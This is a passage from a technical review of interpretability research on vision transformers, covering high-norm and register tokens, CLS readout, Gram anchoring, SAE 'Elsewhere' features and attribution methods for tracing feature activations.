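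Researchers call a token that absorbs attention in this way an attention sink. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) show that sinks can also distort maps that score each patch by how much keeping it raises the probability of the predicted class. To compute these scores, they repeatedly removed about 90% of an image's patch tokens partway through a network. SigLIP 2, an image–text model with no CLS or register tokens, forms its sinks on patches. Always keeping its five highest-norm tokens reduced the impact attributed to areas outside the object's bounding box by up to 62%. Much of the background's apparent importance had therefore come from disrupting the sinks rather than from what the background showed.

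### Information from the CLS token

Register neurons explain how a token's vector becomes long, but not how the token acquires information about the rest of the image. That information can reach it only through attention. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) trace much of it to the CLS token. Whenever a patch token attends to the CLS token, it takes in a share of the CLS token's value vector, a process they call CLS readout.

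They followed readout through DINOv2-L on 100 images with outlined objects. Their "rogue" patches were pure background patches that received more attention from the CLS token in the last layer than any patch on the object did. These patches changed in a consistent order:

1. In layers 13 to 15, their attention to the CLS token rose, peaking at 0.40 in layer 15.
2. Around layer 17, their norms began to increase sharply.
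3. In layers 18 to 20, the CLS token began to concentrate its own attention on them.

The norm increases at the layer where Jiang and colleagues located the register neurons, so the two accounts are consistent, with attention bringing information into the token and an MLP then increasing its norm.

To test whether readout causes the later changes, Ma and colleagues limited how much any patch could attend to the CLS token. They redistributed the excess attention among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

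| Maximum attention to the CLS token | Mean norm, rogue patches | Mean norm, object patches | Mean norm, other background | CLS attention to rogue patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 0.115 |

The steady decline is good evidence of causation. The outliers are unlikely to have just moved to other patches, because the average norms of the other two groups fell as well. Such a move could also have caused the decline, since the researchers chose the rogue patches before the intervention.

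But readout is not the only cause. Even without readout, the high-norm tokens in DINOv2-L still had more than twice the norm of the others. Blocking readout in DINOv2-g reduced their mean norm from 478 to 53, close to normal, but in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 it fell only from 109 to 89. SigLIP 2 forms high-norm tokens even though it has no CLS token.

In OpenCLIP, blocking readout improved segmentation based on cosine similarity, even though it barely changed the token norms. Ma and colleagues gave each patch the class whose text vector had the highest cosine similarity with it. On PASCAL VOC 2012, this scored 33.4% mIoU with the original model and 40.5% with readout blocked. A test-time register of the kind Jiang and colleagues introduced, which targets the long tokens, reached only 35.1%. Most of the improvement from blocking readout therefore seems to come from changing the tokens' directions,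 not from shortening the longest ones.

Blocking readout cannot undo what the model learned during training. Two further repairs are meant to do that. Removing directions associated with the CLS token from the patches' value vectors raised the score to 43.0%. Fine-tuning with a penalty on unusually uneven readout raised it to 45.1%, though some of that gain may come from the extra training. Ma and colleagues have not trained a model from scratch without readout.

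### Why dividing by the norm does not help

High-norm tokens are easy to detect, but scaling every token to length 1 would not correct a cosine heatmap, because cosine similarity already does this scaling. These tokens affect the heatmap through their direction.

Readout also changes a token's direction. Ma and colleagues prove that this can accumulate over layers, using a simplified transformer. It has no MLPs, layer normalisation or learned projections, and its value vectors are the tokens themselves. A patch token p_i and the CLS token c change from one layer to the next as follows:

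$$p_i^{(\ell+1)} = p_i^{(\ell)} + w_i\,c^{(\ell)} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad c^{(\ell+1)} = 2\,c^{(\ell)}$$

Here w_i is the attention that patch i pays to the CLS token and w_ij the attention it pays to patch j. The weights may differ between layers, but for each patch they always sum to 1. The CLS token doubles in length at every layer but keeps its direction. The relative deviation ρ measures how far the most distant patch token is from the CLS token, as a fraction of the CLS token's length:

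$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\max_i \|p_i^{(\ell)} - c^{(\ell)}\|}{\|c^{(\ell)}\|}$$

The proposition states that if every patch gives the CLS token at least a share ε of its attention in every layer, then

$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell$$

and the cosine between every patch token and the CLS token approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

The proof is short. Let e_i = p_i − c be a patch's deviation from the CLS token. Because the attention weights sum to 1, subtracting the CLS update from the patch update leaves

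$$e_i^{(\ell+1)} = e_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,e_j^{(\ell)}$$

If the longest deviation has length E, the first term has length at most E. The weights in the sum add up to at most 1 − ε, so the second term has length at most (1 − ε)E. The longest deviation therefore grows by a factor of at most 2 − ε while the CLS token grows by a factor of 2, so the ratio of their lengths is multiplied by at most 1 − ε/2.

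With ε = 0.1, the bound shrinks by 5% per layer, so after 20 layers it is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of its starting value. Suppose every patch token starts at right angles to the CLS token and has the same length, so that ρ starts at √2 ≈ 1.41. After 20 layers, ρ is at most 0.51. Since the cosine is at least √(1 − ρ²) when ρ is below 1, every patch has a cosine of at least 0.86 with the CLS token.

These numbers describe the simplified model, not DINOv2. The softmax ensures that every patch attends to the CLS token, but the weight may be tiny. With ε = 0.001, the bound would still be 99% of its starting value after 20 layers. The proposition also treats all patches alike, so it does not explain why only certain patches become rogue or why their norms rise so sharply, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. It does establish that modest readout, repeated over many layers, is enough to align patches with the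 CLS token.

Suppose a token's first component represents "dog" and its second represents the patch's own content. A lawn patch starts as (1, 5), so a heatmap for the "dog" direction (1, 0) shows a cosine of 0.20 there. If the patch takes in information from the CLS token and becomes (50, 5), its cosine rises to 0.995. Scaling the token to length 1 gives about (0.995, 0.100), which has the same cosine with "dog" because scaling doesn't restore the original balance between the components.

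However, high-norm tokens do not always appear bright. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that the register with the largest norm in DINOv2-g had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, because a few very large components dominated the vector. An earlier study had taken a similar result for high-norm patches as evidence that those patches contain nothing specific to the image. Lappe and Giese point out that layer normalisation shrinks the very large components before attention uses the token, so information in the other components can still have an effect.

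Suppose the lawn patch also has a third component of 1,000, making it (50, 5, 1000). Its raw cosine with "dog" is now only 0.05, so it would look dark even though it has 50 times as much of the "dog" component as it started with. If a later step shrinks the third component, the same patch becomes bright. If the feature direction also has a large third component, the patch could be bright or very dark even before that step, depending on the signs. The appearance of a high-norm patch therefore depends on where in the network the researcher reads the tokens.

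Large components can cause problems even when no patch has an unusually long vector. *DINOv3* describes a few components that have very high values in every patch of every image and that grow with depth. It reports that removing them from the trained model made little difference to performance. It recommends applying the model's final layer normalisation to final-layer tokens, but warns that this can harm tokens from earlier layers, for which standardising each component or using principal component analysis worked better.

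### Which models have high-norm tokens, and what they store

Whether a model develops high-norm tokens depends on its training method as well as its size, so the original link to size was too simple. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed the main findings for DINOv2-g, but also found high-norm tokens in small versions of DeiT-III and in OpenCLIP-B. The tokens in OpenCLIP-B reached higher norms than those in the larger OpenCLIP-H. The small and base versions of DINOv2 had no high-norm tokens.

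They also warn against equating high norm with high attention. In DINOv2-L, some patches stood out on the attention map but not on a map of the final tokens' norms. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Jiang et al. and Ma et al. both found that norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last block, so both groups measured them one block earlier.

The loss of local information also varies between models. In OpenCLIP-B, high-norm tokens were much worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels, but slightly better for predicting the patch's exact position (8.2% against 6.8%). Both position scores are so low that we can infer little from them about what either kind of token has lost.

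Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose instead that high-norm tokens act as a "texture sink" that stores texture and structure. They trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens, then had a vision-language model describe the patches that most activated each feature. The register features mostly received labels for high-level concepts, while the high-norm features received labels for texture and background structure.

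Their second piece of evidence comes from removing the five most active features from the high-norm tokens. This lowered the cosine similarity between the model's original and altered representations by only 0.31%, while doing the same to the registers lowered it by 48.17%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the high-norm tokens hardly matter.

But Varma and colleagues studied layer 8 of DINOv2-small, and neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in that model. Varma and colleagues selected the longest 2.37% of its patch tokens, the share of outliers in DINOv2-g. Any set of tokens has a longest 2.37%, even if those tokens behave like the rest. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the longest tokens in DINOv2-small were not concentrated on uniform patches and predicted the image's class about as well as ordinary tokens (57.0% against 55.6%).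 The 0.31% result probably describes ordinary tokens that are slightly longer than the rest.

The labels also miss any information a token holds from elsewhere in the image, because they describe only the patch under it. If a token over a blank wall stored the type of aircraft in the picture, a vision-language model given that patch would still describe a wall. Varma and colleagues found a similar grouping of features when they projected the activations into CLIP's space, but this does not test whether the tokens contain information about the whole image.

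The large effect for registers is also hard to interpret. Removing the five least active features had almost the same effect as removing the five most active (47.05% against 48.17%). If each token has only six active features, as one summary of the SAEs reports, the two sets could share four. Varma and colleagues instead suggest that the register system fails once the disruption passes a threshold. Replacing one register with its average changed the cosine similarity by about 0.01, but replacing two caused a drop of about half. Under either explanation, the figures measure how much the model depends on working registers, not on particular concepts stored in them.

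### What registers leave unchanged

Registers remove high-norm patches, but Shi and colleagues found that they do not raise Point-in-Box. This is compatible with the probing results of Darcet and colleagues, in which registers hardly changed the ordinary patch tokens. If those tokens also contain information about the whole image, one of them can become the brightest background patch once the high-norm patches are gone.

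DINO provides further evidence that inverse focus can occur without high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found no such tokens in DINO, yet in the tests by Shi and colleagues its best-matching patch lay outside the object's box in more than half of the images. High-norm tokens can make a heatmap worse, but they cannot explain every case of inverse focus.

Registers can also make a map look more trustworthy than it is. An attention map shows how strongly the CLS token attends to each patch, and readers often take it to show which patches produced the model's summary of the image. Lappe and Giese tested this assumption in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They restricted attention in the last layer to either the patches or the registers, then checked whether the CLS outputs preserved the original pattern of similarities between images.

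In the small and base models, the output from patches alone matched the original almost perfectly. The match was much worse in the large and giant models, where the CLS token also attended more to the registers. In the giant model, the registers alone reproduced the original output better than the patches did. In one example with a clean attention map, the map accurately showed how attention was divided among the patches, but their combined contribution was almost perpendicular to the attention layer's full output (cosine −0.0092). Not all images had such an extreme mismatch.

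This result limits how far the constant-vector experiment by Jiang and colleagues applies. A constant vector could not reproduce the differences between images, so the registers in DINOv2-g must provide image-specific information that the model uses, whereas OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 could classify images without such information in its outliers. The two models differ in size and training, and neither experiment shows which difference matters.

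Removing the registers would not solve the problem in the largest model. In the original DINOv2-g, which has no registers, the CLS token's final state came mainly from its own earlier content, carried forward by the residual stream, and the patches in the last layer contributed little. Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a CLS token in the hidden layers, though they have not tested whether this would reduce accuracy.

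The experiments concern attention maps, but their results also matter for interpreting cosine heatmaps that use the CLS token as the feature direction. In a large model, a bright patch on such a heatmap resembles the CLS token's summary of the image but may not have contributed to that summary.

### Gram anchoring

DINOv3 shows most clearly that patch tokens can lose local information without developing unusually large norms. The model has four registers, and its patch norms stayed stable throughout training, but its patch-similarity maps deteriorated and its patch tokens became more similar to the CLS token. Segmentation accuracy declined after about 200,000 training steps, while image classification continued to improve.

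The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the model as a reference, called the Gram teacher. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\|_F^2$$

Each row of X_S is a patch token from the model in training, scaled to length 1, and X_G contains the corresponding tokens from the Gram teacher. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the cosine similarity between every pair of patches. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of cosines. The tokens can change as long as their similarities to one another stay close to those in the earlier model.

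The team began using this loss after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. Teachers from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well, but one from step 1,000,000 was harmful, presumably because its own patch tokens had already deteriorated. Giving the teacher images at twice the usual resolution, then shrinking its token grid to the normal size, added about 2 points of mIoU on the ADE20k segmentation benchmark.

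Gram anchoring preserves the similarities between patches, while a concept heatmap shows each patch's cosine similarity to a fixed feature direction. Rotating all the patch tokens in the same way would change these cosines but not the Gram loss. The loss also does not include the CLS token.

However, the loss limits a general drift of patch tokens towards the CLS token. Suppose two patch tokens start with a cosine of 0, as in the teacher, and both move until their cosine with the CLS token is 0.9. Their cosine with each other must then be at least 0.62, so the loss would penalise the change.

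Tokens may stop describing their own patches even when these relationships are preserved. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compares standard Gram anchoring with a version that starts from a DINO checkpoint. It measures how well tokens match corresponding places in different views of an image, and how well a probe can recover visual properties computed from a patch's pixels. In a Base model, the DINO version greatly improved matching but had small, mixed effects on how well the probe recovered visual properties. In a Large model, it improved the probe's results in deep layers but did not consistently improve matching. A smooth map of similarities between patches is therefore weak evidence that the tokens have kept their local visual information.

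## Features that respond everywhere except on the object

Class information in background tokens can appear as a separate feature. Fel and colleagues found SAE features in DINOv2 that are active over most of the background and inactive on the object, yet seem to depend on the object being in the picture. They call these "Elsewhere" features. By their account, the inverted activation map is accurate, because the feature's meaning includes the object's absence from the patch.

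### How Fel and colleagues found them

The model is DINOv2-B with four registers, which turns an image into 261 tokens: 256 patches, four registers and the CLS token. The SAE has 32,000 features, of which an average of eight are active on each token. Every decoder vector must also be a weighted average of real tokens, with no negative weights, which makes the dictionary more consistent from one training run to the next. (In practice it averages 128,000 cluster centres, computed from the tokens of 1.4 million ImageNet images.)

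To find the features that matter for classification, the researchers used a linear probe that predicts ImageNet classes and ranked features by their average contribution to each class score. A feature's contribution to class c is z_k (d_k · w_c), where w_c is the probe's weight vector for that class.

The probe is linear, so the features' contributions add up to its score, apart from whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. But importance only measures how much a feature contributes to the probe's score. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so high importance does not show that the model learned the feature in order to recognise rabbits.

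Averaging also favours features that cover a large area. Suppose a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 10 on each of the 40 patches that show the rabbit, and an Elsewhere feature has an activation of 2 on each of 200 background patches. Each feature's activations add up to 400. If the two directions match the class weights equally well, the features are equally important, although the rabbit feature is five times as strong where it is active.

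An Elsewhere feature ranked among the three most important features for several ImageNet classes, and the published examples are rabbit, fox and cat. In a blog post about the work, Fel and colleagues make the broader claim that each ImageNet class tends to have two dominant features, one active on the object and one active everywhere else.

### The case for negation

The argument runs as follows:

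1. The feature is active on patches around the object and inactive on the object itself.
2. If the object disappears from the image, so does the feature's activation.
3. The feature is therefore not a background detector, which would stay active on an empty lawn.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the feature represents a kind of negation: "the object exists elsewhere, but this token is not the object". They warn that its heatmap could mislead people into thinking that the classifier relies on the background, because people usually assume that a feature is about the patches where it is active.

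The evidence for the second step comes from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image many times and records how the feature's activation changes. A location's RISE score is the average activation over all masks that leave it visible. With 8,000 masked images per explanation, the highest scores fell on the animal, not on the patches where the feature was active.

This is good evidence that the feature depends on the animal, but it doesn't show that the feature vanishes without it. Suppose each mask has an even chance of hiding the rabbit, and the activation is 10 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The rabbit then scores 10 and other locations score about 5. If hiding the rabbit only lowered the activation to 6, the scores would be 10 and about 8. The colour scale is usually stretched to fit the range of scores, so the two maps would look the same. Masks also leave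 unnatural gaps in the picture, which may themselves affect the tokens. Replacing the rabbit with realistic grass would be a more direct test, but the appendix on Elsewhere features describes only masking.

The researchers also don't say in the appendix how many classes or images they tested. They call the pattern prevalent and a fundamental strategy of vision transformers, which is a lot to conclude from three illustrated animal classes and one model.

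The masking also doesn't show which kind of object the feature depends on. A feature that meant "there is an animal elsewhere" would fade too when the rabbit was hidden. If the importance scores average over images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a feature active only in rabbit pictures would have a very low average, so a high rank may suggest a broader feature, but it doesn't settle the question. Replacing the rabbit with a fox of the same size would show how specific the feature is.

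Fel and colleagues suggest that such features are useful because DINOv2's classifier reads the average of the patch tokens along with the CLS token. Evidence for "rabbit" counts equally in that average wherever it appears in the image, so spreading it out could help when something partly hides the animal. They did not test this, and it is in some tension with their second step, because a feature that disappears when the rabbit does can't help when the rabbit is completely hidden.

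### Leaked class information as an alternative

Fel and colleagues are more cautious in the conference version of the paper. They call the evidence "suggestive" and mention another interpretation, "distributed off-object evidence", in which the information that the image contains a rabbit spreads to tokens all over the picture, for instance by leaking from the CLS token. A background token would then represent "rabbit in this image" without indicating whether its own patch shows one. Hiding the rabbit would remove the feature in this case too, so the masking experiment cannot distinguish leakage from negation.

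Leakage alone does not explain why the feature is inactive on the rabbit, where the same information should be available. The SAE could be the cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that in SAEs for language models, a general feature is often inactive when a more specific one is active. For example, one feature responded to most words that start with S but not to "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its decoder vector included some of the "starts with S" direction.

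Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and reproduced it with artificial data. The data contained four features at right angles, and the second occurred only when the first did. The SAE learned one feature that was active for "first but not second" and another whose decoder vector was the sum of the two. When both occur, the SAE can then reconstruct the data perfectly with one active feature instead of two, and Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the training loss. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes the result as one feature for A and another for "B except A", where A occurs only with B.

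Elsewhere features fit the pattern that absorption would produce, though nobody appears to have tested them for it. "This patch shows a rabbit" implies "this image contains a rabbit". If the specific feature absorbs the general one, then in a rabbit picture the general feature stays active only on patches that do not show the rabbit. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that absorption tends to be higher when an SAE allows fewer active features, so the limit of eight per token makes this explanation more likely.

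The constraint on decoder vectors supports the same explanation. If every token of a rabbit picture contains leaked information, any average of rabbit tokens also contains it, and the SAE can't easily subtract it without negative weights. A feature built from rabbit tokens would therefore already include "rabbit in this image", so the general feature would have nothing to add on the rabbit.

High-norm tokens probably don't explain Elsewhere features. This model has registers, which prevent such tokens from forming on patches, and an Elsewhere feature covers most of the background rather than a few scattered patches. But leakage can still occur without high-norm tokens.

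Class evidence in this model is still stronger on the object overall. Schaffer and colleagues applied the pretrained classifier of DINOv2-B with registers to individual patches, and in 97.9% of images the object's patches had a higher average score for the correct class than the other patches. So an Elsewhere feature can be among the most important for a class even though the total class score is higher on the object. With DINOv2-L with registers, the object's patches scored higher in only 41.1% of images. In DINOv2-L without registers, images of animals had inverted maps in the second-to-last layer while other images showed no clear preference, so rabbits, foxes and cats may not be typical of ImageNet.

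*Object Context Leaves a Halo* (Kumar and Jain, 2026) measured how far an object's influence extends into the background. Using 900 photographs, it compared the token for a patch in a full image with the token for the same patch in a crop. In the fifth block of DINOv2-B with registers, background tokens 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed 20% more than tokens at least 64 pixels away, after matching for position in the image. Beyond 16 pixels, roughly the width of one patch, the excess was close to zero. By the last block, the excess near the object had largely faded too.

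A feature that is active across a whole lawn can't come from a halo this narrow. But the comparison would not detect an influence that reached all background patches equally, because near and distant tokens would change by the same amount. Cropping also changes a token's position in the grid and removes more than the object. Kumar and Jain say experiments that remove the object or replace the background are still needed.

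### How to tell leakage from negation

We can distinguish leakage from negation by looking at what the object's own tokens contain before the SAE processes them. Suppose the first component of a token represents "rabbit in this image" and the second represents "rabbit on this patch". A background token is (2, 0) under either account. With leakage, a rabbit token is (2, 2), because it also carries the information about the image. With negation, it is (0, 2), because the first component means "rabbit elsewhere, not here".

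Now suppose the SAE can use only one feature per token. With leakage, it can learn the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which reconstruct both tokens exactly. With negation, it can learn (1, 0) and (0, 1). In both cases (1, 0) looks like an Elsewhere feature:

| Score for the direction (1, 0) | Background, either account | Rabbit, leakage | Rabbit, negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
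| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Dot product | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The activation maps are identical with and without leakage, and both cosine maps are brighter on the background. Only the dot product shows that, with leakage, the rabbit token contains as much of the direction as the background tokens do.

A researcher could test a real model by photographing a lawn with and without a rabbit, then averaging the change in the tokens of patches that look the same in both pictures. This average gives a direction for "rabbit elsewhere" without relying on the SAE. The researcher could then measure how much of this direction the rabbit's own tokens contain. A value near zero would be strong evidence for negation, but a high value would be weaker evidence for leakage, because the directions for "rabbit elsewhere" and "rabbit here" might overlap.

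A second test would be to train another SAE with more active features per token. If absorption causes the gap over the rabbit, the gap should tend to shrink. It might not close, though, because Chanin and colleagues found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate absorption.

### Border and position features

Segmentation relies on a different group of features. Fel and colleagues ranked features by importance for labelling the patches of ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, and all the top 50 were active along the edges of objects. The objects varied widely and included animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines.

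A single heatmap of a border feature is easy to misread. If the feature responds along the outline of a rabbit's ears, "ears" seems a natural label, and only images of other objects show that the feature marks edges. The location of its response is informative, unlike that of an Elsewhere feature, but only about where the object ends. Averaging the scores over the object can also hide the feature, since most of the object's patches lie away from the edge.

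Some features respond to a position in the image, regardless of what the picture shows. Three features in the dictionary are weakly active across the entire dataset and mark the left, right and bottom of the image. A heatmap of the "bottom" feature would highlight the grass in a typical landscape photograph and the same patches in a photograph of the sky.

Fel and colleagues detect such features by averaging each feature's activation at every token position over 1.4 million images. After scaling the averages p_t to sum to 1, they compute the entropy:

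$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{261} p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on all 261 tokens has the maximum, about 5.56. A feature spread evenly over the left half of the patch grid would have an entropy of 4.85. This check identifies features that prefer particular positions, but it would probably miss Elsewhere features, because rabbits appear in different places and averaging blurs the gaps they leave.

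The same analysis found hundreds of features that are active only on register tokens. Many represent properties of the whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Heatmaps leave out the registers, so these features' activation maps are blank for every image, even when the features are strongly active.

### Local and image-wide features in CLIP

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, sort features by what they call information scope, meaning how much of the image a feature draws on. They trained SAEs on the final patch tokens of three CLIP models and gave each feature a Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). The calculation has five steps:

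1. Find the five images that activate the feature most.
2. Cut two overlapping crops from each image, with the second crop one patch lower and one patch further to the right.
3. Record the feature's activations on the patches that both crops contain, and scale each map to sum to 1.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two maps, which is the average distance the activation has to travel to turn one map into the other.
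5. Divide by the diagonal of the shared grid and average over the five images.

If the shared grid has G patches on each side and M₁ and M₂ are the scaled maps for image m, the score is

$$\mathrm{CDS} = \frac{1}{5\,G\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

The shared patches have the same pixels in both crops. Only their positions and a thin strip of surroundings differ, so a feature that responds to the content of individual patches should respond to the same patches in both.

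Most features scored low, but each model also had separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the main peak and the others and treated features above it as image-wide. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the threshold of 0.14 corresponds to an average movement of about 2.6 patches, although the crop moved by only one patch in each direction.

| CLIP model | Threshold | Image-wide features | Their activation on high-norm tokens | Their activation on other tokens |
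|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 0.14 | 7,247 of 24,576 | 83.5 | 1.7 |
| L/14 | 0.20 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 171.6 | 2.7 |
| L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.13 | 10,445 of 32,768 | 173.7 | 8.9 |

The image-wide features are active mostly on high-norm tokens, which often changed position when the crop moved by one patch. This supports the view that these tokens hold information about the whole image. It also means that the peak of an image-wide feature's CLIP heatmap may move to another patch after a tiny change in framing.

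Ro and colleagues saw similar patterns in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT-III. In DINOv2-Base, they classed patch tokens as high-norm if their norms exceeded 100, although Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers in a model of that size. Ro and colleagues read the second-to-last layer, which may explain the difference.

The researchers also removed each group of features from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on what was left. For CLIP ViT-B/16, removing the local features cut segmentation mIoU on ADE20K from 25.9% to 11.7% and ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9%. Removing the image-wide features slightly raised both, to 26.0% and 75.5%. But the local group is more than twice as large, and they did not compare it with random groups of the same size. In the 336-pixel model, removing either group improved ImageNet accuracy, so the division does not cleanly separate useful features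 from useless ones.

A feature can have a low CDS even when its cause is not local. An Elsewhere feature would probably score close to zero, because the rabbit appears in both crops and the feature stays active on the same background patches. A feature that responds to the left of the image would also score low, at most about 1/13 (0.08) in ViT-B/16, because it would stay at the same grid positions while the picture moved diagonally by one patch. Both would count as local, although the first depends on an object elsewhere in the picture and the second on position alone. A high score is more informative because the pixels in the shared patches are identical, so only a change in position or surroundings can have changed the activation.

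## Where a feature is active and what causes it to be active

Moving a crop by one patch can reveal that a feature depends on more than the patch where it is active, but not which pixels it depends on. To find those pixels, Han and colleagues take a feature's activation on one token as the target and trace it back through the network to the input patches. They call the result the feature's effective receptive field (ERF). If z is the activation of feature k on the chosen token of image I, the ERF is the set of scores

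$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\; A(p \mid z, I)) : p \in I\}$$

where A measures how much the input patch p contributed to z.

The term "effective receptive field" comes from research on convolutional networks. A unit's theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that could affect it, and its effective receptive field is the smaller region that has most of the influence. In a vision transformer, the theoretical field is the whole image after a single attention layer, so it doesn't narrow down which pixels could affect a feature.

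An activation map shows how active a feature is on each token, while an ERF shows how much each input patch affects that feature on a single token. Explaining a whole activation map could therefore take a separate ERF for each active token. Han and colleagues draw the ERF for the token where the feature is most active.

### Four ways to trace an activation

The simplest choice for A is the gradient ∂z/∂p, which measures how fast z changes as the colour values of patch p change. Its length gives one score per patch. A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can be close to zero for an important patch if the activation has levelled off. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025) also finds that gradients flow unevenly back through transformers, which makes explanations based on them less faithful.

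Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight path from a blank image I′ to the real one:

$$A(p) = (p - p') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial p}\big(I' + \alpha(I - I')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here p′ is the blank version of the patch. The scores of all the patches sum to the difference between the activations on the real and blank images.

AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers. LRP starts with the activation as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer. In a linear layer, each input x_i receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to each output j:

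$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{\sum_{m} w_{jm}\,x_{m} + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product between the two factors. The share that goes to the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. If the softmax turns inputs x into outputs s, the rule is

$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

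*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this rule by multiplying each softmax input by its gradient. It shows that the whole method is equivalent to gradient times input, with changes to the backward step for products, normalisation and activation functions. An older variant treats the attention weights as constants, according to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025). It therefore cannot explain why a token attended to one patch rather than another.

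KernelSHAP uses no gradients. It hides many random sets of patches, records the activation each time and fits a linear model to the results:

$$z(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{p \in S} \phi_p$$

S is the set of visible patches, and N is the total number of patches. Each set gets the weight (N − 1) / [C(N, |S|) · |S| · (N − |S|)], where C(N, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The fitted φ_p approximates patch p's Shapley value, which is the change in z when patch p appears, averaged over every order in which the patches could appear. RISE, which Fel and colleagues used on "Elsewhere" features, averages the activations instead of fitting a model.

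These methods can give different answers even for a simple feature. Suppose a feature depends on two objects, and a and b measure how present each object is, from 0 to 1. Both objects are fully present in the image, so a = b = 1. The table compares a feature that needs both objects with a feature that needs only one of them.

| Score for each object | Both needed: z = 10ab | Either is enough: z = 10 · min(1, a + b) |
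|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 |
| Drop in z after removing this object | 10 | 0 |
| Rise in z after adding this object to a blank image | 0 | 10 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are the same in both columns. An ERF made with either method can show that both objects contributed, but not whether both must be present for the feature to be active. To find that out, a researcher has to remove or add the objects one at a time.

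### Tracing a cosine

The same methods work for a cosine heatmap if the target is c = cos(x_i, d) instead of a feature activation. The gradient at the token is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{\|x_i\|}\left(\frac{d}{\|d\|} - c\,\frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}\right)$$

and backpropagation carries it from there to the pixels. An SAE feature below its threshold has a gradient of zero, so there is nothing to trace, but a cosine can be traced on any patch, including a dark one.

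Changing a token's length does not change its cosine similarity with the feature, so the gradient of the cosine with respect to the token is perpendicular to the token. Multiplying the gradient and the token component by component therefore gives positive and negative terms that sum to zero, which is an awkward starting point for AttnLRP. Treating the token's length as a constant avoids this problem because the target becomes proportional to the dot product. However, the effective receptive field (ERF) then misses anything that raises the cosine by removing other content from the token, and a background patch may be bright mainly because its token contains little besides the feature.

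Integrated gradients need no such change. Their scores sum to the cosine in the real image minus the cosine at the same position in the blank image. If those are 0.35 and 0.30, the map accounts for only the difference of 0.05. The other 0.30 is already present in the blank image, perhaps because of the component that all tokens share.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, apply integrated gradients to a cosine target in ResNet50. They trace the match between a later layer and a concept direction back to concepts in an earlier layer, not to pixels. On 100 ImageNet images, deleting the earlier concepts in the order given by integrated gradients lowered the best cosine faster than deleting them in the orders given by other attribution methods. Adding back only the concepts with positive scores sometimes raised the cosine above its original value, so some of the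 omitted concepts had been lowering it.

### The insertion test

Han and colleagues studied CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers. For each layer they trained one SAE on 5 × 10⁸ patches from ImageNet. They then tested whether tracing finds the patches that produce an activation:

1. Rank the patches of an image by importance.
2. Start with a blank image.
3. Add the original patches one after another, beginning with the most important.
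4. Measure how quickly the feature's activation recovers, using the area under the curve.

The baseline ranked patches by the feature's own activation, as an ordinary activation map does. Tracing recovered the activation faster than this baseline, and AttnLRP did best of the four methods. Tracing helped a little even for features whose activation maps already looked sensible. The 2026 paper describes the same comparison more cautiously, reporting that tracing "generally outperforms" ranking by activation and that integrated gradients came close behind AttnLRP.

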